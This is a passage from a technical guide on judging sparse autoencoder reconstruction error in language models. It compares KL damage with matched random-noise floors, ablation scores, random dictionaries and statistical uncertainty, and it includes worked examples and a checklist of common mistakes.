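B makes the same error as A plus a perpendicular component of length 34.6 that doesn't change the model's predictions. B's ratio is still only a quarter of A's, because its larger error norm raises the floor. C has the same ratio as B but preserves the predictions better. Only the error norm and the KL divergences themselves distinguish B from C.

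B isn't necessarily a worse SAE than A. If the extra component is information the model never uses, leaving it out may make the dictionary simpler, as at layer 10 of GPT-2 small. If the extra component instead moves the activation to a place where the later layers compute the same answer differently, the dictionary may describe a computation that the original model doesn't perform. The KL ratio is the same in both cases, but the distance between the later activations and the originals can help distinguish them.

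## Other reference points for the size of the damage

A noise floor shows whether an SAE's error does more harm than a random error of the same size. It doesn't show how much of the model's ability remains when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activations, or whether an SAE with an unlearned dictionary would do as well, so researchers use other reference points for those questions.

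| Reference point | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Random perturbation of the same size | Is the direction of the error especially harmful? |
| Activation replaced by zeros | How much of the model's performance survives, compared with destroying the activation? |
| Model trained with less compute | How much weaker has the model become? |
| SAE with a random dictionary | Did the SAE have to learn its directions to get this score? |
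| Random direction in place of one dictionary direction | Does this direction affect the output more than others do? |

### Loss recovered and the KL score

The most common scores compare the SAE with ablation, which here means replacing x with zeros at every position:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{\mathrm{CE}_{\text{ablated}} - \mathrm{CE}_{\text{SAE}}}{\mathrm{CE}_{\text{ablated}} - \mathrm{CE}_{\text{original}}}, \qquad \text{KL score} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{SAE}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{ablated}}}$$

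CE is the cross-entropy loss. Both scores are 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for an SAE that does as much damage as ablation.

Ablating the residual stream is an extremely low bar. It removes all information about the text, so the later layers receive the same input at every position and the model makes the same prediction everywhere. Suppose GPT-2 small has a loss of 3.3 on some text, and ablation raises it to 10.8, the loss of a model that gives all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary equal probability. The gap is 7.5, and even large increases in loss are small next to it:

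| Increase in loss | Loss recovered | Fall in the correct token's probability (geometric average) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 99.3% | 5% |
| 0.15 | 98.0% | 14% |
| 0.50 | 93.3% | 39% |
| 0.75 | 90.0% | 53% |

An SAE could therefore score 90% while cutting the probability of the correct token by more than half.

In results from Anthropic, SAEs recovered most of the loss despite sizeable reconstruction errors. For the residual stream of a four-layer transformer, an SAE with about 33 active directions had a normalised squared error of 16% and recovered 90% of the loss. A much sparser SAE, with fewer than nine active directions, had an error of 25% and still recovered 84%.

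The score also depends on what is ablated. Suppose zeroing the output of one MLP raises the loss by only 0.1, because the rest of the stream is intact. An SAE for that output would score 95% if it raised the loss by 0.005. If zeroing the whole stream raises the loss by 7.5, an SAE for the stream would get the same score while raising the loss by 0.375, which is 75 times as much. Replacing activations with their mean instead of zeros also changes the denominator. If mean ablation of the whole stream raised the loss by 4.5, an SAE that raised it by 0.5 would score 89%, compared with 93% under zero ablation.

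One can still recover a comparison with noise from these scores by computing the same score for the noise. The ablation term cancels when we divide the amounts by which the two scores fall short of 1:

$$\frac{1 - \text{loss recovered}_{\text{SAE}}}{1 - \text{loss recovered}_{\text{noise}}} = \frac{\text{increase in loss from the SAE}}{\text{increase in loss from the noise}}$$

Noise might score 99.3% in the first table row, and an SAE might score 98.0% in the second. The scores look almost the same, but the noise falls 0.7 points short of 100% and the SAE falls 2.0 points short. Dividing 2.0 by 0.7 shows that the SAE does about three times as much damage. The same division turns two KL scores into a KL ratio.

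### Compute-equivalent loss

Gao and colleagues proposed a more demanding scale, based on the pretraining compute needed to train a language model to the same loss as the model running on the SAE's reconstructions. Their SAE with 16 million directions scored 98.2% against zero ablation, but substituting its reconstructions into GPT-4 raised the loss to that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

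Both figures can be true because loss falls very slowly as compute grows. Let R be the part of the model's loss that more training could remove, and suppose it shrinks in proportion to compute raised to the power −α. A model whose loss is higher by Δ then corresponds to this fraction of the original compute:

$$\left(1 + \frac{\Delta}{R}\right)^{-1/\alpha}$$

The numbers in this example are invented but plausible. If ablation raised the loss by 10, a score of 98.2% would mean an increase of 0.18. With R = 1.5 and α = 0.05, the compute equivalent would be 1.12⁻²⁰, or about 10%. Halving the increase to 0.09 would raise the score only from 98.2% to 99.1%, but it would raise the compute equivalent from about 10% to about 31%.

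This scale is useful for judging whether a reconstruction is good enough to replace the original activation. It requires a curve of loss against compute for comparable models, which OpenAI had for GPT-4 but which doesn't exist for many public models. It also has the weaknesses of cross-entropy. An SAE that lowered the loss, as ScopeSAE did, would appear to add compute, no matter how much it changed the predictions.

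The compute equivalent also doesn't explain the damage. An SAE could score 10% because its errors are large or because they point in harmful directions. Computing the equivalent for matched noise as well would separate these causes. With the same invented numbers, noise that raised the loss by 0.06 would correspond to about 46% of the compute, and the drop from 46% to 10% would be due to the direction of the SAE's errors.

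### SAEs with random dictionaries

A good reconstruction might not require a meaningful dictionary. With tens of thousands of directions to choose from, an SAE might approximate most activations even if the directions were random. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training SAEs with some of their parts fixed at random values.

In their frozen-decoder SAEs, the dictionary directions are random and fixed, so the SAE learns only when and how strongly to use each one. In soft-frozen SAEs, the directions start random and can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its initial direction. In frozen-encoder SAEs, the encoder's weights are fixed at random values, and training adjusts only the activation thresholds and the dictionary directions.

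Korznikov and colleagues trained these versions and ordinary SAEs on residual-stream activations from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, using 500 million tokens. The results below are for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with dictionaries of 73,728 directions and an average of 160 active per token. The SAEs use BatchTopK, a variant of TopK that fixes the number of active directions per batch instead of per token.

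| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen, cosine at least 0.80 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Soft-frozen, cosine at least 0.90 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| Soft-frozen, cosine at least 0.95 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| Frozen decoder, isotropic directions | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |
| Frozen decoder, covariance-matched directions | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
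| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The soft-frozen SAE also scored 0.88 on automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained one. In this test, one language model describes what activates a direction, and another uses the description to predict which texts will activate it.

The effect on the model's predictions follows a similar pattern. Korznikov and colleagues report that frozen decoders and encoders did modestly worse than trained SAEs in both KL divergence and cross-entropy. Soft-frozen SAEs closely matched fully trained ReLU SAEs and sometimes beat them, but ReLU is the oldest of the designs they tested and reconstructs less well than BatchTopK and JumpReLU. If the scores are normalised against ablation, a modest gap in scores could correspond to a large difference in damage.

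The soft-frozen dictionary is only partly random, because a cosine similarity of 0.8 allows each direction to turn by up to 37° from its starting point. A direction that turns this far can reach a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with any concept that was perpendicular to its starting point, while two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given concept has practically no chance of lying within the permitted range of any starting direction, so the SAE can't match it exactly. But the SAE can learn a good approximation, and this seems to improve reconstruction a great deal. In the table, explained variance rises from 0.430 for a fully frozen isotropic dictionary to 0.691 when the directions can move by just 18° (a cosine of 0.95).

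The fully frozen dictionaries are therefore the cleaner test, and trained SAEs reconstruct far better than these do. Across both models, fully trained SAEs explained significantly more variance than frozen versions in all 30 comparisons. They scored significantly higher in only 21 of 30 comparisons on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on RAVEL. So training clearly improves reconstruction, but these two benchmarks provide weaker evidence that the learned directions are better than random ones.

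The choice of random distribution matters here, as it does for noise. Drawing the frozen directions from a Gaussian with the covariance of real activations, instead of isotropically, raised the explained variance from 0.430 to 0.570 in Gemma and from 0.268 to 0.426 in Llama. An isotropic dictionary puts many of its directions in dimensions where activations hardly vary.

### Why a random dictionary is not a noise floor

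A noise floor randomises the direction of the SAE's error but keeps its length, whereas a random dictionary changes the SAE itself and so changes both. In the table, the soft-frozen SAE with a minimum cosine of 0.80 leaves 21.5% of the variance unexplained, compared with 14.8% for the trained SAE, so its typical error is about 20% longer. With covariance-matched frozen directions, the error is about 70% longer than the trained SAE's.

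An SAE can do well in one comparison and badly in the other. If the soft-frozen and trained SAEs caused the same KL divergence, the soft-frozen SAE would have the lower KL ratio despite its cruder dictionary, because its longer errors would raise its noise floor by about 45% under the quadratic formula. A trained SAE could also beat every random dictionary and still have a KL ratio of 4, if its few remaining errors fell in directions to which the model is sensitive.

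A random dictionary therefore helps to judge whether a benchmark score is evidence of learned concepts, but not whether an SAE's errors are unusually harmful for their size. Testing that for a frozen SAE requires a noise floor built from its own errors.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested how reconstruction relates to the features an SAE learns, using artificial activations built from 3,200 known features. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, mainly the most common ones, while TopK recovered 43%. Low reconstruction error is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has learned the right features, whichever reference point one uses.

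### Controls for single dictionary directions

Researchers also use random perturbations to test individual dictionary directions. A larger effect than random noise counts against the SAE when the perturbation is the SAE's error, but in these tests it counts in the SAE's favor because it suggests that the model uses the direction.

In a preliminary experiment at Anthropic, Jack Lindsey used an SAE on the residual stream after the third layer of a four-layer transformer. For each dictionary direction, Lindsey took tokens on which it was active, removed it or doubled its strength, and measured the average increase in the model's loss. The random controls moved the activation as far as the removal did. Lindsey considered isotropic noise a weak control and added a stronger baseline, along with more structured perturbations of matched length. The results generally supported the idea that SAE directions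 influence the output unusually strongly.

Later results are more mixed. Lee and Heimersheim found that in GPT-2 small, sparser SAEs have more influential dictionary directions. *Finding Features in Transformers* found that in newer models, most SAE directions had about the same effect as mixtures of real activations. However, contrastive directions, such as the average difference between English and Mandarin activations, changed the model's response at much smaller perturbation lengths, so the method can detect directions with a special effect where they exist.

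In *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) show how much the choice of control can matter. They fine-tuned three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters on synthetic medical notes containing names, patient IDs, phone numbers and email addresses, then looked for SAE directions that would stop the models from revealing this information. For each model, layer and type of data, they chose the direction that most reduced the log-probability of the correct answer on a small set of examples. They tested it on other examples by subtracting twice its current contribution, which flips the contribution's sign instead of just removing it.

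The isotropic control kept the length of the change at every token but replaced its direction with a random one. Lee and colleagues used the same random direction at all positions in a text because the SAE direction is also the same at every position. Independent noise at each position would partly cancel and make the control too weak. For four of the cases, they added a second control that used 20 other directions from the same SAE's dictionary.

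The table shows the change in the average log-probability of the correct name:

| Model and layer | Chosen direction | Isotropic control | Other SAE directions | SAE controls stronger than the chosen direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, layer 16 | −1.06 | −0.001 | −0.007 | 0 of 20 |
| Qwen, layer 18 | −1.38 | −0.88 | −1.04 | 2 of 20 |
| Llama, layer 8 | −4.57 | −1.97 | −6.60 | 14 of 20 |
| Gemma, layer 20 | −2.80 | −7.52 | −9.10 | 20 of 20 |

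At layer 8 of Llama, the chosen direction cut the probability of each token in the name to about 1% of its former value, on geometric average. This was more than twice the effect of isotropic noise, so the direction would have passed a test that used only that control. But 14 of the 20 other SAE directions had a larger effect. As with reconstruction errors, a direction can look special compared with isotropic noise but ordinary compared with perturbations that better resemble what the model normally processes.

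Of the 36 combinations, 17 looked successful by log-probability alone. Lee and colleagues also required the correct tokens to fall in the model's ranking and the chosen direction to have at least five times the effect of isotropic noise on both measures. Only one of the 17, the name at layer 16 of Llama, met these requirements, and lowering the factor from five to two would have admitted only two more. The successful intervention barely changed the model's accuracy on three question-answering tests. The interventions at layer 18 of Qwen and layer 20 of Gemma lowered accuracy by 12 to 34 percentage points, so they had damaged those models in general.

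Lee and colleagues had picked the directions for their large effect and drew the controls at random. This favored the chosen directions, which makes the failures more convincing. But each test changed only one direction at a time, so several directions together might still control the personal data.

### How reliable SAE benchmarks are

Small differences in score between SAEs, or between an SAE and a random baseline, may be due to chance. Chanin measured this variation by running each benchmark five times, with different random seeds, on the same Gemma Scope SAE. If s is the standard deviation of the five scores, the scores of two SAEs tested once each must differ by about 3.93s to be significantly different at the 95% level.

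| Benchmark | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| RAVEL, combined score | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, one direction | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 500 directions | 0.351 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 directions | 0.094 | 0.083 |

For TPP with 50 directions, the smallest reliable difference is almost as large as the score itself. On sparse probing, the frozen, covariance-matched random dictionary scored 0.692 and the trained SAE 0.721. This difference of 0.029 is below the threshold for a reliable difference between single runs, and it wasn't significant in Korznikov and colleagues' own test over three runs either. The random dictionary may be almost as good for this task, or the benchmark may be too noisy to show that it is worse.

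Repeating a benchmark on one SAE doesn't capture all the chance variation, because training the same design again gives a different SAE. Chanin therefore trained four similar SAE designs three times each. Only seven of 34 metrics allowed the designs to be distinguished with confidence, and four of these measured reconstruction. On several of the other metrics, the best design differed in each training run. Reconstruction measures may therefore be more dependable than most of the suite, which is encouraging for noise comparisons. However, Chanin didn't test KL ratios, whose random draws add further variation.

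Some benchmarks can't detect reconstruction error. Chanin shuffled the dictionary of a Gemma Scope SAE, so that each strength multiplied the wrong direction. This ruined the reconstruction, but the sparse-probing score only fell from 0.858 to 0.857 and the automated interpretability score stayed at 0.790, because both tests use only the strengths. The score on RAVEL, which tests how changing the activation affects the model's output, fell from 0.697 to 0.290.

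No benchmark in SAEBench compares the effect of an SAE's error with that of a random perturbation of the same length. Newer proposals focus on other gaps. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) sets out five criteria for a good dictionary and uses the standard reconstruction scores to measure one of them, completeness. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training three frozen baselines alongside any new SAE design, which would test its dictionary but not its errors. Researchers who want a noise floor will therefore probably have to compute it themselves.

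## Running the comparison and reading the result

A noise comparison needs only a language model, an SAE, some text and enough computing time to run the model repeatedly. It requires no training or labelled data. Five random draws from each of three baselines take 15 runs per text. The original activations, the SAE's reconstructions and a check for numerical noise take three more. Most of the effort goes into keeping everything except the direction of the error the same across these runs.

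### Choosing the site, the text and the positions

"Layer 6" can mean the input to layer 6 or its output, and some software counts layers from 1 instead of 0. An SAE given activations from a neighbouring layer may still return plausible vectors, so comparing its FVU with the published figure is a useful check.

Some SAEs also rescale activations before encoding them. OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2 subtract the average of each vector's coordinates and then normalise the vector. For one of these dictionaries, Delisle and Tan found that the share of variance unexplained outside the dominant direction was 10.9 times the overall FVU in the original activation space, but only 1.03 times in the normalised space. One should undo the rescaling before computing ε, because the later layers receive the vector in its original units.

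The test text should be new to the SAE, and the activations used to estimate the covariance and build the mixtures should come from other texts. Both sets of text need the same context length, preferably the one used to train the SAE. In Pythia-160M, Delisle and Tan found that a single direction accounted for 88% of the variance with contexts of 128 tokens, 67% with 512 and 33% with 2,049. Covariance-matched noise estimated at one context length could therefore be quite wrong for another.

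Developers often leave start-of-text tokens and other extreme activations out of SAE training, and the SAE may then fail badly on them. One public SAE for Qwen3-8B had an FVU of 1.02 on all tokens, slightly worse than always returning the mean. When Delisle and Tan left out the 0.8% of tokens with the largest activation norms, the FVU fell to 0.24. When they trained SAEs for GPT-2 without such tokens but used them at every position, the model's loss was 5.32, compared with 4.11 for SAEs trained on all tokens. Every run should keep the original activations at positions the SAE was not trained on, and the averages should exclude those positions.

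One can replace the remaining positions all at once, as the published GPT-2 comparisons mostly do, or one at a time. Replacing a single position is the better test of individual errors because they can't build up across positions.

### A substitution that changes nothing

Before adding any noise, one should replace x with itself. Shan (2026), in *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer*, ran four checks of this kind on Qwen2.5-7B: adding a zero vector, passing the activation through unchanged, replacing it with itself, and replacing it with a stored copy. The stored copy is the most useful check here because the SAE's reconstruction is inserted into the model in the same way. If the code writes to the wrong layer or shifts the positions by one, this check will produce a large KL divergence.

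Even a correct program can produce small differences between runs of the same model. Computers round numbers, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions, which can change with the batch size or the type and number of processors. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) measured the effects in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*. In one example, a model using the 16-bit format bfloat16 had generated the same text under two configurations, but then gave "know" a probability of 49.75% as the next word in one and 46.64% in the other. The probabilities they list give a KL divergence of about 0.002 between the two predictions. This is probably larger than usual, since they chose a point where the two outputs were about to start to differ.

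A divergence of 0.002 from rounding hardly matters if the SAE's is 0.2, but it matters a lot if the noise is still on the activation plateau. Rounding acts like another small perturbation, so it adds roughly the same amount to both KL divergences and moves their ratio toward 1. If the true values were 0.006 for the SAE and 0.002 for the noise, an extra 0.002 on each would lower the ratio from 3 to 2. Yuan and colleagues found that 32-bit arithmetic removed nearly all of the variation. If that takes too much memory, one can at least run every substitution with the same batch size on the same hardware, and compute norms and KL divergences in 32 bits.

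The statistics also need a check. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a null test that compares two samples from the same model, so any difference it finds is a false positive. A similar test for a noise floor is to treat a single isotropic draw as the SAE's error and compute its KL ratio against the other draws. The ratio should be 1 within its margin of error.

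### The main runs

The following code stores a KL divergence for every token and every draw. `run_with` runs the model with the given activations at the chosen layer and leaves the excluded positions unchanged.

```
for text in test_texts:
    x, original = run_and_record(text)
    s   = sae(x)
    eps = norm(s - x)                  # one value per token
    save("eps", eps)
    save("cosine", cos(x, s))

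    save("null", kl(original, run_with(text, x)))
    save("sae",  kl(original, run_with(text, s)))

    for k in range(draws):
        for baseline in (isotropic, cov_mixture, real_mixture):
            v = baseline(x)            # a fresh direction per token
            y = x + eps * v / norm(v)
            save(baseline, k, kl(original, run_with(text, y)))
```

If the reconstructions are much shorter than x, the comparison should also include the equal-cosine vector at the norm of SAE(x), because equal-distance noise can turn the activation by a very different angle than the SAE does.

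Researchers should measure the perturbation's length after the model has stored the result, because rounding can change it. In bfloat16, a coordinate near 3,000 can only be a multiple of 16, so rounding may move it by up to 8. Shan accepted a random control only if its length, rounded to 16 bits, was identical to that of the real intervention. *DV-Lens* (2026), which compares changes to a model's weights with random ones, allows a mismatch of up to 2.5%. Where KL divergence grows with the square of the length, a 2.5% mismatch would change the noise floor by about 5%.

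The code draws a fresh direction for every token. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) uses a new random vector for each prompt because reusing one would underestimate the noise floor. With a single vector, even millions of tokens would test the model's response to only one direction. A reused vector is a sensible control for an intervention that adds the same direction everywhere, but an SAE's error changes from token to token.

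The number of draws depends on two sources of chance, the choice of texts and the choice of directions. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the corresponding sources in benchmarks, where the questions vary and the model can answer the same question differently each time. If tokens were independent, the variance of a mean over n tokens with K draws each would be

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(V_{\text{text}} + \frac{V_{\text{draw}}}{K}\right)$$

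V_text is the variance across tokens of each token's average KL divergence, and V_draw is the average variance between draws at the same token. Further draws achieve little once V_draw/K is much smaller than V_text, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explains for repeated answers. Wang found that in most benchmarks, variation in the model's answers added more noise than the choice of questions, so averaging helped considerably. Whether this also holds for noise floors is unknown, but both variances can be estimated from the saved draws.

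With millions of tokens, one draw per token may be enough to estimate the mean accurately, but measuring V_draw takes several. *DV-Lens* used a single draw per setting and acknowledges that its comparison therefore doesn't measure the uncertainty across repeated draws. A reasonable plan is to use about five draws per token on all the text and several hundred per token on a smaller sample, which also makes it possible to measure how unusual each SAE error in that sample is.

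The last step is to repeat the noise runs at several multiples of each token's ε, such as 0.5, 0.75, 1, 1.25, 1.5, 2 and 3, and to do the same along the SAE's error direction. Using the same random directions at every length makes the curves smoother. Recording how far the activations after the last layer have moved also helps. Daniel Lee found this distance more predictable than KL divergence in GPT-2 small, since it grew linearly with the length of small perturbations.

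### Measuring the uncertainty

Some predictions are much easier to disturb than others, and this affects the SAE's result and the noise alike. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* reports that the size of the response varied a lot between prompts, but that most of this variation cancelled when the researchers compared directions within the same prompt. One should therefore subtract the noise's KL divergence from the SAE's at each token before calculating the uncertainty of their difference. Miller gives the gain from such pairing:

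$$\mathrm{SE}_{A-B}^2 = \mathrm{SE}_A^2 + \mathrm{SE}_B^2 - 2\,r\,\mathrm{SE}_A\,\mathrm{SE}_B$$

SE is the standard error and r is the correlation between the two sets of scores. If the standard errors are equal and r is 0.8, pairing reduces the variance of the difference by 80%.

Tokens in the same text are not independent observations. They share a topic and a style, and when every position is replaced, one bad reconstruction can damage many later predictions. On a reading-comprehension benchmark with several questions per passage, Miller found that allowing for the shared passages tripled the standard error. For texts of m tokens whose KL divergences have an average correlation of ρ, the standard error grows by a factor of

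$$\sqrt{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Even a correlation of 0.05 makes it 2.7 times as large when m is 128.

A bootstrap that resamples whole texts takes this into account. One draws as many texts as the sample contains, with replacement, computes the KL ratio from all their tokens, and repeats this at least 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the resulting ratios is the confidence interval. If several texts come from one article, one should resample articles instead, as Delisle and Tan do. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for simple averages but appropriate for more complicated estimators. The KL ratio is one of these, since it divides one average by another.

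The delta method, a standard approximation, gives a quick check on the bootstrap. With S texts of equal length, let a_s and b_s be the mean KL divergences of the SAE and the noise in text s, b̄ the mean of the b_s, and R the KL ratio. Then

$$\mathrm{SE}(R) \approx \frac{\mathrm{sd}(a_s - R\,b_s)}{\bar{b}\,\sqrt{S}}$$

where sd is the standard deviation across texts. In a simulation with clustered data, *Applying the Delta method in metric analytics* (2018) obtained an average standard error of 0.00908 this way, against a true value of 0.00895. If the texts differ in length, averaging within each text first and then across texts gives short texts too much weight and can give a different answer.

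These intervals describe one SAE. A claim about a design requires several training runs, as in Chanin's tests of the benchmarks.

### Ratios, medians and ranks

Averaging per-token KL ratios can give a very different result from dividing the mean SAE KL by the mean noise KL. Suppose the SAE has KL divergences of 0.02 and 1.0 on two tokens, and the noise has 0.001 and 0.5. The ratio of the means is 2.04, but the mean of the ratios, 20 and 2, is 11. The first token dominates that average even though neither substitution changes the model's output much there.

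An identity quoted in *Design-Based Ratio Estimators and Central Limit Theorems for Clustered, Blocked RCTs* (2020) explains the difference. If u is the SAE's KL divergence at a token and v is the noise's,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{u}{v}\right] = \frac{\mathbb{E}[u] - \mathrm{Cov}(u/v,\,v)}{\mathbb{E}[v]}$$

The mean of the ratios is too high whenever the largest ratios occur at tokens where noise has little effect, as we should expect on an activation plateau. Using the mean of the ratios instead of the ratio of the means can change a conclusion. *Do group ensemble statistics bias visual working memory for individual items?*, a replication of a visual memory experiment, reports that the mean of the ratios had shown a significant effect in each of the team's earlier attempts, while the ratio of the means from the same data never did. The ratio of the means is also slightly biased in small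 samples, but the bias should be negligible with thousands of texts.

A few tokens with very high KL divergence can determine the ratio of means. Lee and Heimersheim acknowledge that relying on means may oversimplify how the model responds. Comparing the median and the 90th and 99th percentiles of both distributions shows whether the SAE is worse on most tokens or only on a few.

To see how unusual individual errors are, one can rank the SAE's KL divergence among those of many random draws at the same token. If b of w draws do at least as much damage as the SAE, the probability of a result this extreme by chance is

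$$\frac{b+1}{w+1}$$

assuming that the SAE's error is just another random draw. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) sets out when this formula is exact. The added 1 counts the SAE's own result. Without it, an SAE that did more damage than every draw would get a probability of zero, which no finite number of draws can justify, as *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) points out for permutation tests. With 99 draws the lowest possible value is 0.01.

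The distribution of these values over many tokens is more informative than any single value. If SAE errors behaved like random draws, about 5% of tokens would have a value of 0.05 or less. A share of 30% would mean that SAE errors are unusually damaging at many tokens, even if their average KL divergence were close to that of the noise.

### Equivalent noise

The KL ratio compares the damage done by the SAE's error with the damage done by random noise of the same length. Another measure, the equivalent noise, is the length of random perturbation that changes the predictions as much as the SAE does, given here as a multiple of ε. A value of 1.5 means that noise has to be 50% longer than the SAE's error to change the predictions as much.

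For very small perturbations, the equivalent noise is the square root of the KL ratio. Near the edge of a plateau, the two can differ greatly. The table adds the equivalent noise to the invented example from earlier, in which the plateau ends at a length of 30 along the SAE's error and 40 along random noise.

| Error norm | KL ratio | Length of noise with equal KL | Equivalent noise |
|---|---|---|---|
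| 20 | 1.0 | anything up to 40 | undefined |
| 38 | 17 | 48 | 1.26 |
| 45 | 2.8 | 55 | 1.22 |
| 60 | 1.5 | 70 | 1.17 |
| 100 | 1.2 | 110 | 1.10 |

Noise only 26% longer than the SAE's error would do as much harm, even though a ratio of 17 makes the SAE look terrible. On the flat part of the curve, equivalent noise is undefined because many lengths do the same tiny amount of damage.

The matching multiple is the one at which the noise's mean KL curve reaches the SAE's mean KL divergence, estimated by interpolating between the lengths tested. If the curve never gets that high, the result should be reported as a lower bound, such as "more than 3". Searching for a match at each token separately can bias the comparison if failed searches are dropped. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in a related experiment in *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse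 Autoencoder Codes*. They changed a sentence's grammatical number or gender by transferring the strengths of a few SAE directions from another sentence, and rescaled alternative versions of this change until their KL divergence equalled that of the original version. In their main test, 26 of 504 searches found no match at up to twice the starting length. Extending the limit to four times recovered 139 of 203 failed searches across their experiments. These recovered cases generally differed more from the original version than the earlier matches did, so dropping the failures would have overstated the agreement.

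Their results also show that equal length does not guarantee equal damage. In 304 new tests on Llama-3.1-8B, versions matched in total length differed from the original by an average of 0.181 log-odds in their effect on the model's preference between two answers. When Zhang and colleagues matched KL divergence instead, the difference fell to 0.021. Part of this improvement is expected because the KL divergence includes the probabilities of the two answers.

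### A worked example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the mean KL divergence is 0.30 for an SAE and 8 for zero ablation. The noise sweep gives the noise size that matches the SAE's KL divergence. If isotropic noise has a KL divergence of 0.24 at 1.5ε and 0.42 at 2ε, it reaches 0.30 at about 1.67ε.

| Substitution | Mean KL | SAE's KL ratio | Equivalent noise | KL score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
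| SAE reconstruction | 0.30 | | | 96.3% |
| Isotropic noise | 0.10 | 3.00 | 1.67 | 98.8% |
| Covariance-matched mixture | 0.27 | 1.11 | 1.06 | 96.6% |
| Real-activation mixture | 0.28 | 1.07 | 1.04 | 96.5% |
| Zero ablation | 8.00 | 0.04 | | 0% |

The SAE does three times as much damage as isotropic noise, and real-activation mixtures do 2.8 times as much. The mixtures therefore account for 0.18 of the 0.20 gap between the SAE and isotropic noise, or 90%. Most of the SAE's apparent excess damage comes from comparing it with noise that doesn't reflect how activations vary.

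Whether the remaining 7% is real depends on the uncertainty. Suppose the bootstrap gives a 95% interval from 0.99 to 1.15 for the ratio to real-activation mixtures. The interval includes 1, but that alone doesn't show the SAE and the mixtures are equally harmful, because an imprecise experiment with an interval from 0.5 to 2.3 would include 1 too. *A Calibrated Instrument* therefore fixes in advance how small a difference must be to count as no difference. If ratios between 0.8 and 1.25 counted as equal, the first interval would support equality and the second would not.

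The SAE is not accurate, despite the ratio near 1 and the KL score of 96.3%. At a KL divergence of 0.30, the altered model gives tokens sampled from the original model's predictions about 26% less probability than the original model does, on geometric average.

The averages could also be similar even if the SAE did little harm at most tokens and a lot at a few. If the median were 0.06 for the SAE and 0.15 for the mixtures, a typical reconstruction would be less harmful than a typical mixture, and a minority of very bad reconstructions would bring the means together. We also can't tell from the example whether a linear map could predict the errors, or whether they are harmful only at their own tokens. Testing the latter would require the shuffled-error control.

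### What different results support

In this table, "about 1" means that the whole confidence interval lies within bounds chosen in advance.

| Result | What it supports | Useful next test |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 against isotropic noise, about 1 against both mixtures | The errors are as harmful as ordinary differences between activations | Rank the SAE among mixtures at individual tokens |
| Above 1 against all baselines | The directions of the errors are unusually harmful | Add a control with the same pull toward the mean |
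| Below 1 against all baselines | The errors avoid sensitive directions, or contain a large harmless part | Use the equal-cosine baseline and compare later activations |
| About 1, with every KL divergence close to that of the null substitution | Nothing about direction, because all the perturbations are too small | Increase the length |
| Ratio of means above 1, ratio of medians about 1 | A minority of reconstructions causes the excess | Examine the tokens with the lowest chance probabilities |
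| Above 1 with all positions replaced, about 1 with one replaced | Errors build up across positions | Borrow whole sequences of errors from other texts |
| High KL ratio, equivalent noise only slightly above 1 | The error lies near the edge of a plateau | Compare the full curves |
| Different ratios for the two mixtures | The covariance misses something, or a few outliers dominate it | Check the largest eigenvalue |

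Researchers who test every layer will probably find one with a ratio near 1, either by chance or because that layer is unusual. They should report all the layers, or choose one before seeing the results.

### Common mistakes

Giving all tokens noise of the same average length can make the floor far too low. Suppose half the tokens have an error norm of 20 and half have 60. With the invented noise curve used above, their KL divergences are 0.01 and 0.41, which average to a correct floor of 0.21. Noise of length 40 at every token would stay on the plateau and give 0.01. This mismatch typically produces a KL ratio well above 1 on tokens with large errors and below 1 on tokens with small ones. Matching each position also mattered in 24 tests on gender by Zhang and colleagues. Their alternative version pointed in nearly the same direction as the original but distributed its length differently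 across positions. Matching the total length left an average difference of 0.085 in log-odds, and matching each position separately reduced it to 0.012.

Using differences instead of mixtures makes the floor too high. Computing the cosine similarity between each noise direction and x − x̄ reveals this mistake without running the model. The cosine similarity should average about zero for a mixture, but it will be around −0.7 for a difference.

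Outliers can ruin the covariance even when they are rare. The warning sign is that independent draws are almost parallel, with absolute cosine similarities near 1 instead of a few hundredths or tenths. Delisle and Tan show that the remedy depends on the model and on how one prepares the text:

| Model | Share of variance in the dominant direction | After dropping the first position | After also dropping special tokens |
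|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no start token added | 98.2% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5% | 66.7% | 14.9% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% | 91.6% |

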